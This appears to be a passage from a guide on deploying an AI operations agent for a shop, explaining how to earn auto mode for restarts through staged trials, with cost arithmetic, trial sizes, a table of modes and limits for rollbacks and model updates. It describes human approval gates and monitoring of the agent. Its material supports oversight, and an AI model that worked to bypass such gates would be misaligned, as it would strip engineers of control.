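The shop's policy puts restarts in auto mode, but the agent has to reach that mode in stages. The evidence it needs depends on when approval is worth the delay. Suppose a harmful restart costs the shop 2,000 and each wait for approval costs 100. Even if the reviewer caught every harmful restart, approval would be worth the wait only if more than 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5 per cent, of incidents involved one. The trial therefore has to show that the true rate of harmful restarts is below 5 per cent.

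Either 59 incidents without a harmful restart or 93 incidents with at most one would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent makes harmful restarts in fewer than 5 per cent of incidents. A good agent is more likely to pass the longer trial. If its true rate is 1 per cent, it has a 76 per cent chance of passing, compared with 55 per cent in the shorter trial. The engineers must choose the trial length before they start, because a team that keeps extending a trial until the agent passes has weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

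| Step | Mode for restarts | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, replay and harmless requests | None; the agent is not yet connected | Every verdict is the intended one, for the intended reason |
| Two weeks of recorded verdicts | Suggest | Engineers have explained every disagreement with the gate |
| Trial of 93 incidents | Approve | At most one incident with a harmful restart, proposed or carried out |
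| Normal operation | Auto | None of the four events has occurred |

At six incidents a day, the trial takes about 16 days. For each restart, an engineer checks whether the server came back, whether checkout errors fell and whether any payments were lost. If she rejected a restart that would have made things worse, she counts it as harmful.

Rollbacks can't qualify for auto mode this way. If a wrong rollback costs 50,000 and waiting costs 500, the limit on wrong rollbacks is 1 per cent, and the shop would need 299 clean rollbacks. At one a day that takes about ten months, and a new model version would probably restart the count before then. It would be quicker to keep a reliable record of which releases changed the database.

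New model versions affect restarts too. If the shop installed one every month and repeated the 16-day trial each time, restarts would be in approve mode for about half the year. The shop may do better to keep a tested model and update it two or three times a year.
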